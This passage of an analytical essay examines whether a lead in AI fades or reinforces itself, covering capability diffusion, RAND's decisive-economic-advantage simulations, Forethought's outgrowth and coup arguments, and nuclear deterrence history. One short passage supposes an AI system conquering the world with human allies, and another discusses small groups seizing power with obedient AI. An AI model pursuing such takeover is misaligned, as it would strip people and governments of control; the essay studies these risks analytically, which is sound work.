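| 3 | 0.527 | 0.317 | 0.210 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 4.77 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 9.54 |

The gap in loss peaks at about 0.21 between years three and four and falls below 0.10 by year ten. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the same developers grows indefinitely, by 0.48 a year. The choice of scale matters in practice because, as Fogelson and colleagues note, one index that combines many benchmarks into a general measure of capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute.

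The follower's lag also grows, even while the gap in loss shrinks. It reaches the leader's year-five level around year nine, and the leader's year-ten level around year eighteen. So it is four years behind in one case and eight in the other, although its loss is much closer to the leader's in year ten than in year five. (Real followers often raise their budgets or learn from released models, and the lags that researchers have measured are much shorter.)

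Whether a metric is meek or mighty shows where the gap between leader and follower ends up, but very little about its size in a given year. Even on a mighty metric, the gap can grow very slowly. One such metric is the "number of nines", where 99 percent reliability counts as two nines and 99.9 percent as three. Fogelson and colleagues derive that a model's error rate on a fixed task falls roughly in proportion to its reducible loss, so halving the errors takes about 90 times as much compute. In the illustration, the leader gains on the follower by only about 0.07 nines a year and needs nearly fourteen years to get one nine ahead. The gap never closes, but most users might not notice it for a long time.

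### One capability, two answers

In chess, the benefit of a larger computer depends on the opponent. People were once surprised that a computer could beat Garry Kasparov, but a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a larger computer. In a match between two chess engines, the stronger one still has an advantage, even when both are far better than any human player.

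The usual way to rate players gives each one a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an engine's strength grows as the square root of effective compute, that a human's strength stays at 1, and that both developers' engines start level with the human. If the follower's compute grows 4-fold a year and the leader's 12-fold, then after ten years the follower's engine has a strength of 1,024 and beats the human 99.9 percent of the time. The leader's engine beats the human practically always, a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. When the two engines play each other, the leader's wins 99.6 percent of the games.

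This formula ignores draws, and two chess engines that both play nearly perfectly will presumably draw most of their games. Fogelson and colleagues accept that strength may have a limit in some games. Contests such as cyberattack and defence seem less likely to reach such a limit soon, because the software and tactics keep changing.

Their other case is the task horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes half the time. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. This measure is meek and can't exceed 100 percent. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible task. That length has no ceiling, because halving a model's error rate per step lets it complete a task about twice as long, as in the earlier calculation with 20 steps.

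The constants in the paper's appendix imply that, on tasks that take a human one hour, the frontier model's lead in success rate peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and is below 3 points by early 2033. By then, the frontier model's horizon is about 14,000 hours and the fixed-budget model's is 67 hours. The researchers describe their estimates as stylised, and a different growth rate would change the dates but not the pattern.

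### What spreads and what stays with the leader

Some harms require only a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues list reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps of making a weapon. Improvement beyond the necessary level adds little, so a frontier developer is only temporarily the sole actor able to cause these harms, and many weak actors eventually can too. Restricting a rival's access to chips would then only delay the capability, as long as the rival still benefits from some progress in hardware and algorithms.

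The leader keeps its advantage in contests that depend on relative strength. An attacker may always benefit from handling more targets, moving faster and adapting better to an active defender. The weaker side can therefore improve its own capabilities every year and still lose its ability to defend itself. This means a lead in AI can create a lasting change in the relation between two actors, even while new options spread quickly from one to the other.

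Some harms depend both on an attacker's absolute capability and on how it compares with the defender's. A criminal may need only a fixed level of skill to break into a hospital's computers, but the hospital may be using the best available models to improve its defences. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders will use better models to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat worse model helped to design.

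### Limits of the long-run result

The theorems don't cover rewards that depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to the developer of the highest-scoring model, the leader gets it whether it is ahead by 20 points or by 0.02. The score is bounded and the gap closes, but the follower never gets the contract. Some randomness in the scoring would improve the follower's chances, and would improve them more as the scores converged.

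Proprietary progress is a more serious problem, I think the figures suggest, than the theorem alone would indicate.

Fogelson and colleagues reply that the follower still catches up on meek metrics as long as shared progress does not stop completely. That is correct in the limit, but catching up can take a long time. If secrecy cut the follower's growth in the illustration from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the gap in loss would peak at 0.44 instead of 0.21 and would not fall below 0.10 until about year 22.

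Even published progress may help the leader more than followers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with a small budget would benefit less than the average figures imply.

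The gap on a meek metric first rises and then falls, and the rise can last for years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which a few organisations can study powerful models before everyone has them. They add that the same period allows small groups to accumulate power. A leader that used those years to gain lasting control over its rivals would not lose that control when the test scores converged. (Leads that feed on themselves need a different kind of model.)

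Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their argument covers newer training methods. The argument depends on all models learning to predict the same body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Models that learn by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, may keep gaining new skills.

### Running more copies

All of this concerns model quality, but compute also determines how much work a model can do. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI compute already goes into running models rather than training them.

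Developers can use extra inference compute on a single task, for example by letting the model try many times and checking the results. Fogelson and colleagues find that here too, extra compute brings a limited advantage on the usual measures, since a success rate cannot pass 100 percent. The task horizon has no such bound in theory, but so far the returns to extra inference have diminished sharply on that measure as well.

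They leave open what happens when an actor uses a growing inference budget to do more tasks, with the same amount of computation for each. The number of tasks rises in direct proportion to compute, which would make it a mighty metric by their definition. The economic value of those tasks is harder to predict. A company running 10,000 copies of a model may not have enough profitable work for all of them, and a security team using more copies will eventually run out of vulnerabilities to find in a given program.

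In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) explains how heavier use of inference would affect different actors. If each task needs 100 times as much computation, a developer can run a new model on only 1 percent as many tasks at once. Open or stolen weights also become less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay to run the model. Richer users can buy better answers. For instance, OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference compute.

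In the earlier example of a search for a security hole, four people with 10 copies of a model needed about twelve weeks, and a company with 10,000 copies of the same model needed two hours. If the work needs 100 times as much computation, the company takes 200 hours, or about eight days, and the four people take almost 23 years. The company is still a thousand times faster, but the task is now practically impossible for the small group, even though it has the same weights.

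However, falling costs help the small group. Gundlach and colleagues cautiously estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold each year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would disappear in about two years if the task did not become harder.

Ord's argument also makes it harder to tell from training compute alone which actors are powerful. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference could perform like one trained with nearly 10<sup>27</sup>, although it is well below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Ord cautions that many methods stop improving long before inference is increased that much. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a growing view among researchers that training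 thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot be the only basis for regulation.

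## Models in which a lead reinforces itself

In the models of diffusion, a leader stays ahead because it spends more than its followers. Being ahead does not make its next improvement easier. If it did, a leader could extend its lead even over a rival with the same budget.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Such a lead is easiest to imagine after a sudden jump in one project's capabilities. The size required depends on the period. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

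A commenter on KatjaGrace's post cited the Spanish conquests in America as an example, because Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics contributed heavily to these victories and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, answered that an AI system could use human allies too, so its conquest might look like a war between human factions.

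*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites a 2019 argument by Kokotajlo that gradual progress could also lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo reasoned that an industrial-era power with technology thirty years ahead of its rivals' could probably have beaten them all. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years might give the same advantage, and leads of that size are fairly common.

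Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a company has 300 useful discoveries that its rivals lack, and the rivals make 100 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If AI raises their pace to 1,000 a year, they need less than four months, and the company would have to keep 3,000 discoveries secret to stay three years ahead. So the argument works only if the leader makes much of the field's progress itself and keeps it secret.

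Another objection is that physical bottlenecks can slow a leader down. By Sytsma's figures, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Better software can't do much for a leader that is waiting for either. There may also be no level of capability that ends the competition, and a follower that reaches a capability three years late still has it.

In comments under KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano argued that if a project with a billion dollars became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. He also thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it start taking theirs. He made an exception for an abrupt change in which resources matter. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable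 activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He considered this unlikely but worth thinking about.

### RAND's model

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, avoids the problem of the finish line by asking whether a lead grows or shrinks over time. A decisive economic advantage, in his sense, is a regime in which economic feedback makes an initial AI lead widen by itself. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

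- technology (*x*): how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI;
- deployment (*z*): how much AI labour the economy puts to use;
- hardware (*h*): the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI;
- capital (*k*): all other machines, buildings and equipment.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With capital's share of income at 30 percent, the income gap *y* is

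*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

If investment responds quickly to productivity, the capital gap soon equals the income gap, and the formula simplifies to *y* = *x* + *z*. If investment responds slowly, income takes longer to diverge.

At the start, the leader has a temporary head start that adds to its technology, deployment and hardware every year. Once this fades, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year by

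*x*′ = *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *βz*

*z*′ = *ρx* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z*

*h*′ = *μy* + *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h*

The three *λ* terms describe how each gap would change without the feedbacks. They are usually negative, because followers copy technology, adopt AI later and build their own data centres. For example, a *λ* of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. The other terms are the feedbacks. The leader learns from using AI widely, which improves its technology (*β*). Better technology makes AI worth using in more places (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

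If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware can support. Another term then reduces the deployment gap, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

### The flywheel condition

Suppose hardware is plentiful and both damping rates are negative. A lead then grows by itself if

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub> × *λ*<sub>z</sub>

For a lead to reinforce itself, learning from deployment, multiplied by the extra deployment that better technology brings, must exceed the product of the two damping rates. Sytsma calls this loop between deployment and technology the development flywheel. It doesn't require AI that improves itself. The technology gap and the deployment gap would each close if the other didn't sustain it.

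For example, if the damping rates are −0.15 for technology and −0.20 for deployment, their product is 0.03. Feedbacks of 0.1 and 0.2 have a smaller product, 0.02, so the gaps close, but if both feedbacks are 0.4, the product is 0.16 and the gaps widen. If the leader starts 22 percent ahead in both technology and deployment (0.2 on the logarithmic scale) and investment responds quickly, the ratio of the two incomes changes as follows.

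| Year | Income ratio with feedbacks of 0.1 and 0.2 | Income ratio with feedbacks of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 46 |
| 20 | 1.2 | about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

The last figure is absurd. It arises because the equations assume that the feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes. Sytsma calls the equations an approximation and notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would probably settle at a very large but finite size.

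The strength of the feedbacks matters much more than the size of the head start. With the weaker feedbacks, a leader that begins with 55 times the follower's income has only about 9 times as much after twenty years. With the stronger ones, a leader that begins just 4 percent richer ends up with about 39 times as much. Convergence can still be very slow. With feedbacks of 0.1 and 0.2, the gap takes about 22 years to halve, which gives the leader plenty of time to turn its advantage into something more permanent.

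### Two other routes

If better AI speeds up AI research, *λ*<sub>x</sub> can become positive, so that the technology gap grows without any contribution from deployment. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. Within the ranges Sytsma uses, any positive *λ*<sub>x</sub> makes the whole system diverge.

His upper limit for *λ*<sub>x</sub> comes from a rough calculation. AI software has recently been improving at a rate equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggests that automated research could make this three to six times as fast, and Sytsma takes four. That adds three times the current rate. He assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying by the follower:

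0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The two fractions are his assumptions, and the calculation applies only if the leader has automated AI research and the follower doesn't.

The remaining route is through hardware bought with AI income. A shortage of chips might seem to help the follower, since it limits how much AI the leader can run. But the leader is richer and can buy its way out of the shortage sooner. When hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly, the lead widens by itself if

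*β* × *μ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub> × (*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*)

Suppose the damping rates for technology and hardware are −0.15 and −0.20, and learning from deployment is 0.4. If *μ* is 0.05, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0225, so the gap closes very slowly. If the leader reinvests twice as much of its income advantage, the left side rises to 0.04 and the right side falls to 0.015. The gap then grows, doubling on the logarithmic scale in about nine years, compared with three years in the flywheel example with feedbacks of 0.4.

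### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The parameters for learning from deployment and for quality-driven deployment each ranged from 0 to 1, and the one for self-feedback in technology ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. He did 500 runs for each combination of four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment, and each run covered twenty years. He singled out the runs in which the leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income.

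| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens to less than 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
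| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

If two economies start level, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for twenty years to open a hundredfold gap. If the leader then spent 10 percent of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

The author's shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the share of runs with a hundredfold gap as a rounded 40 to 60 percent. About 80 percent of runs diverge by the broader definition, but many of these are mild. In the divergent runs where the gap stays below a hundredfold, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years.

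A longer head start makes the extreme outcome more common but barely changes how many runs converge. This fits the earlier illustration, in which the feedbacks determine whether the gap widens or narrows and the head start affects how large it gets within twenty years. Slow investment mostly delays divergence.

The result depends heavily on self-improving AI. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had positive self-feedback in technology, 80 relied on the hardware loop and only 2 on the flywheel alone. Sytsma explains that a flywheel usually runs short of hardware as deployment grows, and the hardware loop then takes over.

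The headline figure of 40 to 60 percent mostly reflects the range sampled for self-feedback, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5 percent of that range is positive, roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had self-improving AI. Every run with positive self-feedback diverges, and nearly four in five of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about one in twenty of the other 1,500 or so. The model therefore implies that the chance of a hundredfold gap is roughly 5 percent if AI research does not feed on itself and nearly 80 percent if it does.

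### Acting early

Sytsma also tested two responses by a follower, which acts once the leader has five times its income. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, procurement rules and similar barriers. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

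| Measure | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. The left-hand column looks hopeless for the follower partly because Sytsma made the measures weak. Medium denial lowers the self-feedback in technology by only 0.04, so a run with feedback of 0.25 drops to 0.21 and keeps diverging. A measure that took away most of the leader's research computers might do far more.

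Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-improving AI, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower applies it early, and that share falls quickly with delay. Without self-improving AI, the pattern is less clear, and strong denial works about equally well at all the earlier starting points.

The follower would also have more time in those cases. According to the short version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-improving AI, though some simulation runs take only three, and about 14.5 years without it. The simulations leave out whether the follower could deny the leader something it needs. To do that, the follower would have to control something the leader cannot easily replace, such as a supplier of chipmaking machines.

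### Assumptions behind the results

The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, meaning that it can replace people in any job at a fixed rate. A shortage of human workers therefore never limits how much AI a leader can usefully deploy. Sytsma bases this assumption on common definitions of AGI and accepts that it overstates what current systems can do.

In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, though its timing and size may change. The formulas there suit cases in which people and AI can substitute for each other fairly easily, but not cases in which human labour is a real bottleneck. Suppose every product needs an hour of inspection that only a person can do. Once all the inspectors are busy, doubling a bloc's AI labour adds no output, and a larger deployment gap no longer raises the leader's relative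 income.

Sytsma says that the two feedbacks between technology and deployment have no empirical precedent, so he lets each take any value from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely and drawn independently. This is a reasonable way to find out which outcomes are possible, but it doesn't give their probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't claim that it does.

Several other simplifications could bias the results in either direction. The model includes only two blocs, with no allies, and does not explicitly represent trade in goods between them. It treats hardware as a single quantity, although training may run short of chips while deployment runs short of electricity. It also assumes that AI systems always do what their operators want. The model measures income, so it cannot show whether a richer bloc could defeat or coerce a poorer one. That depends on military power, including the weaker side's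 ability to retaliate.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson approaches the same problem with much simpler mathematics in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the piece speculative and says that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. An economy eight times the size of another remains eight times its size. AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output and so pay for still more workers. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Forethought uses the formula

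*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Suppose one bloc begins with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent, and *k* makes them grow at 6 and 4 percent in the first year. After 10 years the larger bloc has 69 percent of world output, after 15 years it has 86 percent, and after 16.5 years it has 98 percent. The formula predicts infinite output soon afterwards, so it must break down before then.

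In this example, the smaller bloc always reaches the larger one's level after a lag of eight years and four months. The gap between their levels still grows without limit, because the leader advances more in each such period than in the one before.

Forethought then considers whether trade might stop this, since the relevant unit is probably a trading bloc. If the United States has 25 percent of world output and all other countries trade freely, they form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent if its share rose as much during the AI transition as Britain's did during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

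No country is self-sufficient either, particularly in chips. Davidson replies that a country with most of the world's output could survive a break in trade. If everyone's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its majority, so it could demand favourable terms without actually breaking off trade. This reply depends on everyone losing about equally. If a leader with 55 percent of world output fell to a third of its previous level while the others fell only to half, its share would drop to about 45 percent and it would fall behind instead.

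Davidson finds technological diffusion the most persuasive objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with inference compute, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, and a competitor who buys a robot can take it apart.

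Selling AI abroad would probably spread production as well. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. American companies would compete to sell this help, since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The robots would then be in Germany, as would the next generation they built. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales and accept lower output at home.

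A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less diffusion, because once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets, and AI systems are easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about leaks seems plausible for algorithms, but it doesn't apply to robots that a customer can dismantle.

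Another objection is that a coalition that outgrows the rest of the world sets a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the coalition together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from splitting off.

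He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc is the most likely to try. For example, the United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Forethought rates a single company's chances lower than a country's, but still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

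Space offers a separate route to dominance, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A leader would become dominant this way only if a modest advantage were enough to take nearly all of the resources in space. Otherwise, a country with 60 percent of the world economy might end up with 60 percent of the solar system's resources.

### Taking power from inside

A company might take control of a state instead of outproducing or outfighting states, a possibility that Christiano's arithmetic about firms and militaries leaves out. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that exclusive access to advanced AI could let a few people inside a company or a state seize power.

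The capability gap that matters here is inside an organisation or a country, between the people who control the best system and everyone else. It need not last long. If a plot takes four months, a six-month lead over every other developer is long enough. A temporary gap could therefore permanently change the relation between rulers and ruled, even if the technology spread to everyone soon afterwards.

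This argument depends heavily on the number of developers. A group with sole access to a powerful model could attack computer systems that nobody else can defend properly. If several companies and the government had models of similar quality, the group would face defenders about as capable as itself. But rough equality between companies gives less protection against people already in government, who may be able to order those companies to cooperate.

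A coup could also remove the main obstacle to outgrowing the world. Forethought points out that a country like the United States would struggle to stop diffusion, because its companies compete for sales abroad and many of its citizens would object to excluding other democracies. A small group that had automated the government and much of the economy with obedient AI could block those sales.

### Evidence from AI research so far

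Self-improving AI produces most of the extreme outcomes in the RAND model, so it matters whether AI is already speeding up AI research. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but the index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research went. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, with each step done in sequence, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

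In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. That month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

Sytsma's calculation gives a rough idea of how far this is from his divergent regime. With his two fractions, a leader whose software improved twice as fast as before, while the follower's did not, would gain about 0.175 a year in self-feedback. For diffusion, he uses an estimate that research knowledge ordinarily loses about 15 percent of its value each year. If self-feedback has to exceed that rate, the leader's software would need to improve about 1.9 times as fast as before for the technology gap to feed on itself. This may count some diffusion twice, since the fraction that survives copying already allows for it, in which case the true threshold is lower. A twofold acceleration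 is therefore close to the level at which the model's behaviour changes, so the lack of one so far is only mildly reassuring.

Acceleration at one company also doesn't by itself show that the gap reinforces itself. If Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese competitors all get the same help from their own models, they all move faster and the gaps between them may stay the same. The OECD found turnover among leading developers, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that already reinforces itself, at least among the models that companies sell.

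The hardware loop may deserve more attention than the simulations suggest. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, and a company can buy compute with its income. Rich companies can also buy it before they earn anything from AI, because investors will lend them the money. As long as outside investors finance a follower as generously as a leader, the leader's higher income gives it little advantage in hardware. The loop would become more dangerous if developers had to pay for their data centres out of revenue.

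## What the history of nuclear weapons shows about superiority

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a leader facing a weaker rival that can still retaliate. At first, they gave the United States an option that no other country had. The United States then held a large lead over the Soviet Union, but by the 1960s it could not attack the Soviet Union without ruining itself.

### Brodie's threshold

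The American strategist Bernard Brodie was among the first to ask what military superiority would mean after Hiroshima. His essay *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), in the book *The Absolute Weapon*, points out that TNT and incendiaries can destroy a city as effectively as an atomic bomb. The bomb mainly reduced the time this took. Ordinary bombing needed at least 500 sorties to do what one aircraft did at Hiroshima, and 500 aircraft with atomic bombs could destroy 500 such cities.

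This difference of degree mattered because a defender can absorb only so much damage. On 28 August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of 101 German flying bombs, or 96 percent, and only four reached London. The city could absorb four ordinary warheads a day for a long time, but not four atomic ones, so a defence that was excellent against flying bombs would have been nearly worthless against atomic weapons.

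Brodie argued that the bomb encourages aggression if an attacker has no reason to fear retaliation. If retaliation is likely, however, even a guaranteed victory isn't worth the damage the attacker would suffer, and it makes "relatively little difference" which side has more bombs. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either country's economy, it hardly matters that one side has 2,000 and the other 6,000. A good chance of retaliation, or the belief that there is one, may be enough to deter an attack.

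Later writers often left out a condition of the argument. Brodie thought a state's position also depended on where it kept its bombs and how it could deliver them, and that one power might gain an enormous lead in aircraft or rockets. He therefore called a guaranteed ability to retaliate the first step in any American security programme.

### Retaliation has to survive the attack

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence did not follow automatically once both sides had the bomb, although many politicians and commentators believed by then that it did. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that a Soviet Union with 10,000 nuclear missiles would still be insane to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost never get off the ground. Even if they stood at separate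 sites, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside the crater, each bomber's chance of surviving the attack would be about one in a million.

Matching the enemy's numbers does not protect a retaliatory force, because one outdated bomb can destroy a whole field of modern aircraft. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. A force that fails any of these provides no second-strike capability, however large it is.

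In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has 2,000 warheads and a defender has 200. The defender keeps one each in 100 underground silos, 40 at bomber bases and 60 on three submarines, two of them at sea and one in port. The attacker fires four warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. Each silo then has a 0.16 percent chance of surviving, so most likely none do. The bomber bases and the submarine in port are easy targets. The attacker has used little more than 400 warheads and has over 1,500 left, but it doesn't know where to find the two submarines at sea, which still carry 40 warheads.

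Those 40 must still receive the order, work properly and get through the defences. If 90 percent succeed at each step, about 29 arrive. Suppose the attacker would call off its plan rather than lose more than five cities.

| Situation | Surviving warheads | Warheads that arrive | Attacker deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has 2,000, defender 200 | 40 | 29 | yes |
| Attacker has 4,000, defender 200 | 40 | 29 | yes |
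| Attacker has 2,000 and finds one submarine at sea | 20 | 15 | yes |
| As above, but its defences stop 80% instead of 10% | 20 | 3 | no |
| Attacker has 2,000 and finds both submarines | 0 | 0 | no |
| Each side has 2,000, the defender's all at 20 known airfields | 0 | 0 | no |

Doubling the attacker's arsenal changes nothing here, while finding the submarines changes everything. In the last row the two sides have equal arsenals and the defender still cannot retaliate. (It could launch before the attack arrived, but then a false alarm might start the war.)

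Keeping a force above the threshold also costs money every year. Wohlstetter noted that an extra bomber base costs the defender much more than the attacker spends on an extra weapon to hit it. The public record showed that America's bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready for combat.

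### What the American monopoly bought

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. If a new option were enough to change the relation between countries, we should see that change in these years. In 1946, Brodie expected the monopoly to be short and thought other countries tolerated it partly because America was so visibly tired of war.

The Soviet Union gave up very little in the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. It rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June 1948 it closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but these were not equipped to carry atomic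 bombs, and the United States had only about 50 bombs at the time. The United States and Britain supplied the western sectors by air for eleven months, until Moscow lifted the blockade.

The US nuclear monopoly may explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes supplying West Berlin. But they had other reasons for caution, such as the prospect of another world war against the largest industrial economy. The airlift's success is probably enough to explain why the blockade ended. The United States was cautious too, and decided against sending an armed convoy by road. The Red Army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe, so the Soviet Union could have retaliated without atomic bombs.

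The United States kept its nuclear lead after losing its monopoly. "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, covers the next five years. Its title refers to the fear that America's nuclear advantage would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. Trachtenberg finds that American officials and officers took the idea of preventive war more seriously than historians had assumed. He also argues that their view of the balance affected how much risk they would accept. They were careful in the first part of the Korean War, when they felt weak, and bolder by 1953, after a large military build-up.

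The United States never launched a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The blogger pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise and that President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths. That seems a fair summary of the outcome, but it leaves open how much of the restraint came from principle and how much from doubt that the attack would work. Once the Soviet Union had bombers and then intercontinental missiles, the United States had less and less chance of attacking it without massive retaliation.

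The American nuclear monopoly complicates the wider question about superiority. The United States had a nearly exclusive option, and the Soviet Union could not respond in kind, yet Soviet leaders kept refusing American demands. The small American stockpile, the large Soviet army and reluctance to kill millions of people all limited what the United States could gain from its lead. Trachtenberg's evidence also shows that some Americans wanted to use the lead because they expected it to end.

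### Whether superiority wins crises

Once both sides can retaliate, it is harder to say what a larger arsenal is for. Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) is the best-known statement of the view that superiority then matters little. Neither superpower could protect its cities by winning the military contest, so in his view the side that cared more about the issue would tend to prevail, regardless of warhead counts. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* draws the implication that rational states would have no reason to care which side the balance favours. In practice the superpowers did care, and the American stockpile alone passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s, a buildup that Jervis's theory can explain only as a mistake or as a product of politics.

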